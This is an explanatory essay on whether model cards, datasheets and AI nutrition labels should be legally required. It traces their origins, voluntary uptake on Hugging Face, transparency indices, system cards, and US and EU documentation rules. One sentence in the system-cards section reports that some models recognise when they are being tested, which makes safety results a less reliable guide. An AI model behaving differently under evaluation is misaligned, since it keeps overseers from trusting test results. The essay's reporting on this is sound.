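# Should model cards, datasheets and AI "nutrition labels" be required by law?

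## What the documents contain and why they were proposed

Model cards, datasheets and AI "nutrition labels" are structured documents that describe an AI model, or the data behind it, for people who did not build it. A model card is a short document supplied with a trained model that gives its intended uses, its test results by group and condition, and its limits. A datasheet is a set of answered questions about why and how a dataset's creators collected it, what it contains, and how others may use it. An AI nutrition label puts similar facts about a product or dataset on one page, in a fixed format copied from food packaging, so that buyers can compare quickly. Researchers proposed the first of these documents in 2018 as good practice. Governments have since required parts of them by law but disagree about whether that was wise.

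The European Union can now enforce the documentation duties that its AI Act places on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as large language models. The United States is dropping a similar duty. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to show its users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the list, which runs from who paid for the tool to how well it performs. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from the federal office that oversees the certification, ends the requirement. Pennic (2026) reported the change in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, using the attributes' nickname, "AI model cards".

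### The model card

The original model card was a response to failures in commercial face-analysis software. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong as much as 33% of the time on darker-skinned women. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that existing documentation, where a model had any, gave buyers almost no warning of such failures. They proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections and completed an example for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

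| Section | What the developer states | The smile detector's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a neural network for images |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, help for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity; tests cover gender and age only |
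| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, and the reasons for them | Four error rates at a decision threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and why the developer chose them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, a minimum if not | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals |
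| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender labels |

The seventh section is the most important. It contains the disaggregated evaluation, which reports test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. A smile detector can label an unsmiling face as smiling or miss a real smile, and the specimen card reports these two mistakes as four rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

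All four overall error rates on the specimen card lie between 0.04 and 0.14, which makes the classifier look decent and even-handed, but the breakdown by age and gender shows differences between groups. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, which means the model often labels older men as smiling when they are not. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate than women. An invented example, using the two ends of the card's range, shows how an average can hide such differences. Suppose the detector labels 1,000 faces as smiling, 100 of them older men, and is wrong about 14% of the older men and 4% of everyone else. It makes 50 mistakes, and the overall error rate of 5% doesn't reveal that the rate for older men is nearly three times as high.

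Splitting the results by gender alone, or by age alone, would still obscure the problem, because it affects people of a particular gender and age. Mitchell and colleagues took this point from discrimination law. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and other plaintiffs lost a case accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

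The sample model card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists skin type as a factor that probably matters but gives no results for it, because the CelebA dataset has no skin type labels. The disparity that prompted the work therefore went unmeasured. Readers can see the omission, though, and making omissions visible is a good part of a model card's purpose.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a second card, for a classifier that scores online comments for "toxicity". Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 treated them far more evenly. A card therefore describes only one version of a model and becomes outdated when the next is released. The card's training data entry begins with the word "Proprietary", so trade secrecy was already a problem when model cards were first proposed.

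### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, covers an earlier step, the data. They posted a draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. Its questions cover seven stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some are routine, such as who funded the dataset. Others are uncomfortable to answer, such as what a sample was drawn from and how, or whether the people the data concerns knew what it was for, consented to its use and can withdraw.

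Answering the questions makes creators think about choices they might otherwise make without noticing, and the answers help later users judge whether the data suits their task. Gebru and colleagues tried the form on two well-known existing datasets, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs. They could not find some of the answers and marked the gaps in red. Creators could have the same problem if a law covered old datasets, since some of the facts may be gone.

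The name "datasheet" comes from electronics, where even the cheapest resistor has one giving its operating limits and test results. Datasheets run from two pages for a resistor to 56 for a microcontroller. Gebru and colleagues gave two reasons why the practice took hold in hardware, which bear on whether the law should require it for AI. Engineers would never buy a component without a datasheet, because they have no other way to know how it will behave. Sellers may also be liable if a component fails in a use they haven't ruled out.

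Neither pressure carried over to AI. Practitioners train models on datasets whose limits they do not understand, and when a model fails, a court may struggle to trace the fault to the data. Gebru and colleagues conceded that this could slow adoption. The electronics comparison is good evidence that such a document can be useful, but it gives little reason to expect that developers will produce one unprompted.

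Recent proposals keep the same basic format. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding only a few questions to cover security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations register no training dataset without a datasheet, which amounts to an internal mandate.

### The rival templates

Several other groups had similar ideas at about the same time. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers only language data. A data statement describes the people whose language a dataset contains, so that a developer can notice when a system trained on one population's language is about to be used with another.

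*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label with seven modules, of which only the basic description is required. People write some modules, and software can compute others from the data. One module compares a dataset with census figures to reveal columns that might act as proxies for race. In a test on a dataset of drug companies' payments to doctors, it showed a slight positive correlation between payments and the white share of a postal district's population.

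*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed documenting the whole service that a customer uses. A speech translation service, for example, may chain together separate models that transcribe, translate and speak, and the combined service can be unsafe even if each model is safe on its own. Suppliers can add test results to a FactSheet but cannot remove old ones.

Companies later adapted the label idea for their customers. Twilio, which sells communications software, publishes "AI Nutrition Facts" for its products in the style of the American food label. Each label lists the underlying model, whether customers' data trains it, and whether a human is involved. It covers data handling more than error rates, so it provides different information from a model card.

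The food label is a tempting precedent because people use it and the US Congress has required it for certain foods since a 1990 law. Holland and colleagues report that most research found a positive effect, though some studies questioned whether the benefits justified the costs. In one survey more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the label when choosing food, and in another about a third said they had stopped buying something because of it, but both surveys relied on people's own reports of their habits. A deeper weakness in the comparison is that AI has no equivalent of the recommended daily value. Food labels give quantities in fixed units against that value, and even that benchmark confused shoppers. Nobody has settled what false discovery rate a buyer should accept in a smile detector, let alone in a sepsis alert.

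### What the authors wanted from the law

All these proposals were voluntary when made, but few authors treated that as a principle. Arnold and colleagues, who were the most explicit, wrote that FactSheets should be voluntary "initially" because suppliers and customers had yet to agree on the contents and producers needed freedom to innovate. They expected customers and peer pressure to make the documents a practical necessity, as happened with Energy Star labels on appliances. They thought outside certification might eventually follow, but probably only for the highest-stakes uses, for regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and for public-sector applications. They worried that forcing outside checks on an industry before its requirements had matured might stifle it, but acknowledged the counter-argument that industry's participation should not prevent legislation.

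Gebru and colleagues were more inclined to favour legislation. They noted that seat belts became compulsory in the United States only in 1968, and that most motorists still had to be persuaded to wear them. They concluded that AI would probably need laws, especially where the stakes are high, as well as public campaigns. Mitchell and colleagues recommended model cards without asking for a law, but one precedent they cited was the US Food and Drug Administration's 1998 legal requirement that drug companies break down trial results by age, race and sex. According to Holland and colleagues, Bender and Friedman thought data statements should eventually be required in system documentation and academic papers. A conference or journal could impose that requirement without legislation.

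"Datasheets for Datasets" anticipated most of what industry would later say about the burden of documentation. A datasheet takes work, which may be harder for small organisations than for large ones. Candid answers can expose a company to lawsuits and bad publicity, or give away a competitive advantage. A company might also hold back a useful but imperfect datasheet while trying to complete it. Gebru and colleagues still believed the burden was small compared with that of collecting and preparing the data, though they offered no measurements to support this.

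Two of the proposals, model cards and FactSheets, also addressed the risk of gaming, but with different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card is only as good as "the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing. Arnold and colleagues worried that a supplier left to choose its own metrics may pick flattering ones. They wanted the metrics and test conditions fixed in advance, precisely enough that customers could repeat the tests themselves. A law that leaves the form flexible would let companies select what they report, but fixing the metrics would require an agreement on measurement that did not exist in 2018.

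Since then, some of the authors have kept working on voluntary adoption. In *Data Statements: From Technical Concept to Community Practice*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman set out to "catalyze community uptake" of their template. But in March 2023, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell also asked for regulation that would oblige organisations to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They did so in a joint statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Anyone who cites the original papers as a case against mandates should take that statement into account.

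### Reader, check and consequence

The effect of requiring model cards depends on three things that the templates mostly leave open, the most basic being who reads the document. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that nearly everyone would, including engineers, buyers, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Holland and colleagues wrote mainly for data specialists. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model affects. One document will struggle to serve all these readers, because a member of the public needs something short that allows comparison, while a regulator can use hundreds of pages and can keep trade secrets confidential. The American health rule directed its attributes to the software's users, while most of the documentation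 under the EU's AI Act goes to regulators on request.

FactSheets follow the "supplier's declaration of conformity", in which a company vouches for its own product based on its own tests. Arnold and colleagues compare this with stricter regimes. American law requires an accepted laboratory to test children's products. For a new issue of shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, reads the company's disclosures, comments on them and expects corrections before investors see the final text. Reviewing disclosures in this way is a middle option that is cheaper than testing every product, but it needs officials who can recognize evasive answers.

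Finally, a law must treat missing documents and false ones separately. On a FactSheet, "Proprietary" is a valid answer to questions about the service's purpose and design, so a supplier can complete those parts of the form and disclose very little. A law that punishes only missing documents will collect many like that. Punishing false statements as well gives readers a reason to trust what is disclosed, but it also increases the fear of lawsuits that Gebru and colleagues described, and a cautious company's lawyers will respond by writing less.

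## What studies of voluntary documentation found

Most research on voluntary documentation looks at one website, Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download AI models and datasets. A model card there is the README file in a model's repository. Hugging Face provides a guidebook, a template of suggested sections and a form-based tool for writing cards without formatting text by hand, and its model-building software writes part of the card automatically. Developers don't have to use any of these, so researchers can see what they do when documentation is easy but optional.

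### Model cards on Hugging Face

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people choosing a model would usually have found one. The cards often contained little information. The team used keywords to detect which recommended sections each of the 32,111 cards included.

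| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers explained how they had built a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Only about 7% of all the models on the site, with or without a card, had a limitations section. Evaluation sections tended to give averages over a whole test set, not the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to show.

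The journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, shows that limitations sections became rarer between 2020 and 2022. Only the sections on training and environmental impact became more common. Software wrote most of the environmental ones, as 542 of the 639 matched the standard text of Hugging Face's automated tools. Software that can record a training run's emissions can't easily judge which uses of a model would be unwise. Hugging Face's own user research found that the sections on uses and limitations were the hardest to write.

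Keywords show that a card mentions a subject, but not whether the statement is true or useful. A developer may leave a section blank out of ignorance as easily as to hide something. Of the 100 most popular cards, 61 had no limitations section. This is probably a bigger problem than the missing cards, since few people downloaded the models that lacked them.

### An experiment with 42 models

Cards and downloads may be linked because good cards attract users, or because the developers of popular models can spare the time to write them. Liang and colleagues tested the first explanation by adding cards to 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One co-author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote about 600 words for each card, which took about 40 minutes. The team measured the change in average weekly downloads from the three weeks before adding the cards to the three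 weeks after, and compared it with the change in 92 similar models it had not altered.

The results differed between the two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggested that Thanksgiving might have masked an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models should have corrected for much of any holiday dip. The journal version omits the experiment from its abstract and reports it in the supplementary figures. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users, and it did not test whether users understood the models better or misused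 them less.

The 40 minutes may be the more useful figure, since Gebru and colleagues had no measurement of the burden. Someone who had not built the models could write a detailed card in under an hour, although running new tests for each group would have taken much longer. If a card raises downloads by 29%, the developers of popular models were giving up many users to save an hour's work, which would be strange if competition reliably produced documentation.

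### Datasets and later counts

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou found a similar pattern among the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 31% of datasets had any documentation. Popular datasets had more complete documentation. Of the 100 most-downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five sections of the official template, compared with 7.9% of datasets with cards but no downloads.

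Even a complete card could devote little space to limitations. In the top 100, descriptions of the data and its structure took up about 70% of the text, while the section on bias, social impact and other limitations took up 2.1%. A third of all the cards had a section on how to use the data, which the template did not ask for, so creators were evidently willing to write more when it helped people use their work.

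More models have cards now. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that just over 31% of models had no card in March 2025, compared with 57% in the 2022 data. Evidence on what the cards contain is less consistent. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports higher rates for other items, with evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%, but it covers only 100 cards.

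Automation seems unlikely to close the gap, because software can't supply information the developer never wrote down. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined about 97,500 "AI bills of materials", which are machine-readable inventories that software generates from a model's repository. The inventories had all the required structural fields but limited information on AI-specific matters, such as datasets, limitations and safety risks.

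### The people who write and read the documents

Interviews suggest some reasons why developers leave sections empty. Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at one large technology company and asked them to answer questions taken from the datasheet. The practitioners' existing documentation was mostly ad hoc. They struggled to guess what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they didn't see how the questions related to the ethical problems they were meant to bring out. They wanted a form that fitted their existing tools and was filled in automatically where possible. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) mentions another interview study, in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

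These interviews cast doubt on whether answering a datasheet's questions makes creators reflect, which is one of the main benefits claimed for datasheets. People can evidently answer the questions without reflecting much. But the sample was only fourteen employees of one company, and they were answering for an interviewer, not for customers or a regulator.

Karen Boyd (2021) tested whether datasheets help readers. She gave 23 participants a machine-learning task with a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The eleven who also received a datasheet used it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. This is the best direct evidence that the documents can do what their inventors hoped, but it comes from a small laboratory study, and an engineer who mentions a problem may still use the data. Above all, the eleven had a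 completed datasheet, which most users of Hugging Face datasets do not.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Hugging Face studies mostly describe small developers. For big companies, the best measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched in 2023. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each satisfactory public disclosure. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators for inputs such as data and computing power, 30 for the model itself, and 36 for its distribution, use and effects.

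Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then sees its provisional scores and can correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average that year. Vague answers earn no points. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained o3 on "diverse datasets", including public, licensed and user-provided information, and gives the statement zero for data acquisition methods.

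| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 55 new indicators and only 9 unchanged; 7 companies submitted reports |

The 2025 edition is still the latest. Its average score is 17 points below that of 2024, at least partly because the assessment changed. The team deliberately made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of them below the average. It also had to compile the reports for six companies that did not submit their own. Those reports scored about half as much as the others, partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders cannot find.

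But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had published the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2, but it issued no comparable list or technical report for Llama 4. Seven of the nine companies scored in both editions did worse the second time.

Public pressure contributed to the earlier rise. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because researchers asked for it and were about to publish a ranking. But according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

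Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, but no other company scored above 46. IBM earned every point for inputs and published the cost of a model, about $10 million, which shows that such disclosure is possible. IBM's example is less useful for judging how disclosure would affect a company at the frontier, because the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power revealed the least about it. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, the same word Google's researchers had used on a sample card in 2018.

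### System cards

The leading developers now document their flagship models in system cards, which are long reports on capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, instead of two-page model cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, and the system cards average 30,700 words each. The good ones contain far more about danger than people expected of model cards in 2018. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has added tests of how its models respond to users who show signs of psychosis or unhealthy emotional attachment. Anthropic discloses that its models sometimes recognise a test and concedes that this makes the results a less reliable guide to real behaviour, which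 suggests that marketing is not its only concern.

Longer cards have not made models easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that laboratories often run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. Long cards can also omit basic information. In the 2025 Index, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask which information companies should publish, for whom, and for what decisions. A hospital choosing between two products would get little help from a 30,000-word report, which suits a specialist who has a few days to read it.

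A voluntary system can break down, as it did when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major public models more powerful than the existing state of the art (Fortune, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental". It published its first card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety, and a fuller version on 28 April. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK politicians had accused the company of breaking a separate pledge from a 2024 summit. That accusation is debatable because the pledge to "publicly report" a model's capabilities set no deadline.

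In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card. It said the model was "not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025), though it also said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests. In July, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model, without a system card (Nolan, 2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, said that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release and document the findings. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism observed that outsiders could not tell who was right.

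These cases come from news coverage, not a count of all releases, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies skip or delay a card. They do show a weakness in the promises, because Google and OpenAI each excused a missing card by putting the model in a category they chose themselves, and no outside body could overrule them.

### Whether competition and reputation are enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving documentation to the market, because a law might add little except paperwork. Developers document the models that people use. In the 2025 Index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. This is presumably because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks questions before buying. Bad publicity also seems to prompt documentation. Google published its card within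 weeks, and xAI was publishing system cards by April 2026, after the criticism of Grok 4.

The case for relying on market pressure is persuasive for information that helps sell a model, but much less so for the rest. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, an overlap that can inflate a model's scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information because details of training data can help copyright plaintiffs and an account of risks can help injured customers sue. But limitations sections were also scarce on Hugging Face, where most developers have little to fear from lawsuits. Market pressure also depends on the customer. The two companies that deal mainly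 with consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5, though Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses.

It is also hard to credit the improvement in 2026 to reputation alone, because by then California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act required some of this documentation from the largest developers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, describes uneven progress and warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private over public disclosure.

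The best recent example of voluntary disclosure is the model card that OpenAI released in November 2026 with a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card gives details of the classifier's evaluation. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised it for giving platforms the information they need to use such a system effectively. Co-author Margaret Mitchell had led the original model card paper. The example can support either side of the debate over a legal requirement. No rule seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish the card, but platforms had until then relied on a handful of opaque classifiers, whose makers had ignored calls for evidence because none of them wanted to go first.

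## What happened where documentation became compulsory

Laws can make developers write documents they would otherwise skip. It is harder to tell whether anyone benefits, because most of these requirements are new or produce confidential documents. Two requirements have left a useful record. Developers of American health software have had to supply model cards for almost two years, and AI companies in the European market have had to publish training data summaries for new models since August 2025.

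| Duty | Main reader | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US source attributes | Users of certified health software | Certification bodies | Loss of certification | In force since January 2025; ends on 28 December |
| EU training-data summary | The public | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
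| EU file on high-risk systems | National authorities | Mostly the provider itself | As above, but lower for small firms | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | The public | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
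| China's algorithm registry | The internet regulator | The same regulator | 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 | In force since March 2022 |

### Model cards in American hospitals

Federal certification of health-record software is voluntary, but a condition of certification worked much like a law because hospitals rely on certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

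The model cards came from a rule known as HTI-1, which gave developers until 31 December 2024 to comply. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, lists some of the "source attributes" developers had to provide, including a tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had to write them in plain language and put them on the screen or behind a link. The list overlapped heavily with the model card that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

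In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement, saying that after nearly a year it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the rule had led hospitals to test algorithms on local data or remove poor ones. When it wrote HTI-1, ONC had expected hospitals to use the information to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. It now believed it had overestimated how much the information would help them.

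But the proposal cited no study of whether people used the attributes. Its evidence that clinicians lacked the time or technical background came from the developers, whose trade association had written to ONC in April 2025, less than four months after the deadline. One year is also a short time for hospitals to replace their software. ONC had a political reason to act, too, because President Trump had ordered agencies to review measures taken under President Biden's revoked order on AI safety.

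Developers had a stronger case that the duty was unfair, because it covered certified health-record software but not similar tools sold by many other technology companies. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike.

The final HTI-5 rule of October 2026 went ahead with the removal. Nonalgorithmic recounts that ONC argued clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and the compliance burden discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters had opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians.

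The commenters have the stronger argument about who reads the documentation. Under the certification criterion, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a "limited set of identified users" switches on the predictive tools, and these people have the most use for a description of what a tool is for. LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), a group concerned with long-term care, asked ONC to ensure transparency through model cards "for algorithm governance and safety". *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on governing AI in hospitals, requires the source attributes on its checklist for new clinical AI tools. It also says the rule led several academic medical centres to adopt model cards for tools they build themselves. The checklist is evidence that somebody intended to read the documents, which is more than ONC had found, but it doesn't show that patients benefited.

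ONC planned to eliminate 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to a comment letter from the California Attorney General (2026) that compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. The agency eventually cut 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It therefore kept some requirements it had meant to abolish, but not the model cards. Its argument about overlapping regulators is only partly right, since many of the tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

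The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, and that it covers the whole rule, including the 14 abolished criteria, so model cards account for only part of it. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for developers of electronic health records, welcomed the rule in general terms without singling out the model cards.

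The removal takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. After that, hospitals that want the same information will have to require it in their purchase contracts.

### Training-data summaries in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on matters such as architecture, training and energy use, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give companies that build products on a model documentation of what it can and can't do. Neither document has to be public. Article 53(1)(d) also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is the only one of the three documents that outsiders can properly assess.

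The summary follows a six-page template from the AI Office. Developers describe their public and private datasets, the web pages they scraped, their use of customers' data, and any synthetic data. They also explain how they dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. For scraped material they list only the largest websites, so a novelist may be unable to tell from even a perfect summary whether a particular book was in the training data.

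*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks, 46 of them on scraped data. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it, for instance by enforcing a copyright. But graders without access to the training data can do little to test correctness, so a clear but false summary could score well.

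An exhaustive search found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. The duty had applied to new models for five months, and many major developers had released updated models in that time, but Blankvoort and colleagues found that none of those developers had published a summary. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty.

It gained that power on 2 August 2026. By December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of the study, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary but did not appear to have one.

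| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| IBM | 0 | None | None | 4 |

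The documents exist because of the law, since companies had no other reason to complete an EU template. It is less certain how much of the rise from five to 80 came from the threat of fines, because companies released many new models during the year, each needing a summary, and the lab kept searching for summaries. The total exaggerates how many companies changed their behaviour. Microsoft published 20 of the 80, and several of its summaries cover old models that don't need one until August 2027. Even so, the largest developers went from no summaries to dozens in the year that enforcement began. Goodwill is an unlikely explanation, because the voluntary disclosures measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index had recently been getting worse.

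The law has been less successful at getting companies to publish anything useful. Only ten of the 64 graded summaries earned at least a B+ on both scores, and none of those ten came from the largest developers. Another 27 got a D+ or lower for usefulness. Pleias, a French company, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, show that a developer can complete the template well. But both make a point of training on open data, so they have less to lose by describing it than a company that fears copyright lawsuits.

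Euractiv reported in August that AI companies disagreed with the EU over the summaries, and according to the AI Accountability Lab, the AI Office is investigating compliance. The companies have a reasonable defence. Under the AI Act's preamble, a summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and in its explanatory notice the Commission weighs readers' interests against business confidentiality. The lab is an outside examiner, and it designed its grades to measure quality, including whether people could use a summary to enforce their rights. A D+ is a poor mark on that scale, but it does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

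A good record of voluntary disclosure did not guarantee compliance. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 Index, yet the lab found no summary for four IBM models and two Writer models. The companies may have published summaries where the lab did not find them, since it describes finding the documents as its largest challenge. That would still be a problem, because the AI Act requires a summary to appear in the same context as the model.

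### Europe's files on high-risk systems

The AI Act sets more demanding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or controls a safety function in a medical device. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, and much of the list resembles the proposals for model cards and datasheets. It covers the system's intended purpose, its limitations, the choice of performance measures, and its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is intended to be used on. It also uses the word "datasheets" for the descriptions of training data, which must cover where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it.

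The file also covers much more than a model card. It must explain the main design choices, the arrangements for human oversight, the risk-management system, and the plan for monitoring the product after sale. The file is confidential, partly because a candid one would help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer a good deal. The provider keeps it for ten years and gives it to authorities if they make a reasoned request.

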